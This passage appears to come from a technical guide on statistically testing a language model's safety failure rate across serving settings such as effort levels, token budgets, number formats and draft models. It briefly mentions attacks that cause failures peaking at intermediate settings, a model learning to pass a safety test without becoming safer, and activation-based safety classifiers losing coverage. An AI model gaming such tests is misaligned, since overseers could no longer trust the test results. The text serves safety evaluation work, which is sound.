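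A developer who cares mainly about the failure rate at the worst setting can skip testing whether the settings are equivalent and instead test each one against a fixed limit. With a limit of 1%, 299 prompts without a failure are enough for 95% confidence, because a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 299 only about one time in 20. If every setting must pass, the developer doesn't need to correct for the number of settings.

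However, such a small test would reject many good models. A model that fails 0.2% of the time at all five effort levels would pass at a given level 55% of the time, but at all five about 5% of the time. Using 1,000 prompts and allowing up to four failures at each level would raise the model's chance of passing all five to about 76% while keeping the 95% confidence.

Picking the highest observed rate also slightly overstates the rate at the worst setting. If the true rate is 5% at all five levels and each level is tested on a separate set of 900 prompts, the highest observed rate will average about 5.8%. Retesting the apparent worst setting on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

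### Reducing the number of settings

Testing only the lowest and highest settings would miss failures in between, though it would save the most work. Attacks on OpenAI's o1 models, R1 models at their default reasoning length, and safety-tuned Ouro models have all produced failures or false refusals that peaked at an intermediate setting. A binary search has the same weakness because it works only if safety changes steadily in one direction.

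A small test at every setting is a better first step. The developer might send 100 prompts to each setting and fully test any with eight or more failures. This would flag a setting with a true failure rate of 15% about 99% of the time and one with a rate of 10% about 79% of the time. It would also lead to unnecessary full tests for 13% of the settings with a 5% rate. The default setting and the highest effort level should get a full test whatever the result, because most people use the default and harmful answers may be more capable at the highest effort level.

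Token budgets can take thousands of values, so the developer can begin with zero and a series that doubles, such as 100, 200 and 400 tokens, then add more budgets on either side of the one with the worst safety results. Budgets near zero deserve close attention because some of the largest changes in R1 models appeared between no reasoning and ordinary reasoning.

Five effort levels, three draft-model configurations, two number formats and tools on or off make 60 combinations, but 15 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of choices at least once. Those 15 would include every effort level with every number format, so testing them could detect a problem like the one in the L1 models, where compressing the weights made safety much worse at a short reasoning budget. It could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular choices are combined.

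Some settings don't need a full safety test of their own. For exact speculative decoding, it may be enough to compare outputs at temperature zero and check the acceptance rule. A setting that relaxes the acceptance rule still needs the full test.

### When to repeat the tests

A test result applies only to the model and serving system that the developer tested, so a provider should repeat the tests after changing the weights, number format, draft model, acceptance rule, routing budget, system prompt or fallback model. It can run a fixed set of prompts on the old and new systems for a paired comparison. It should keep some prompts out of training and replace them over time, or the model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer on other requests.

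Changing only the default effort level shifts traffic to a different level but does not change the rate at the worst setting. If the developer already has a rate for each level, it can calculate the new average without running the model again.

Safeguards that read the model's internal vectors need separate tests. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for Sol and Terra because their internal patterns differ. A provider whose model starts skipping layers or exiting early should likewise check how many harmful answers its classifiers still catch.
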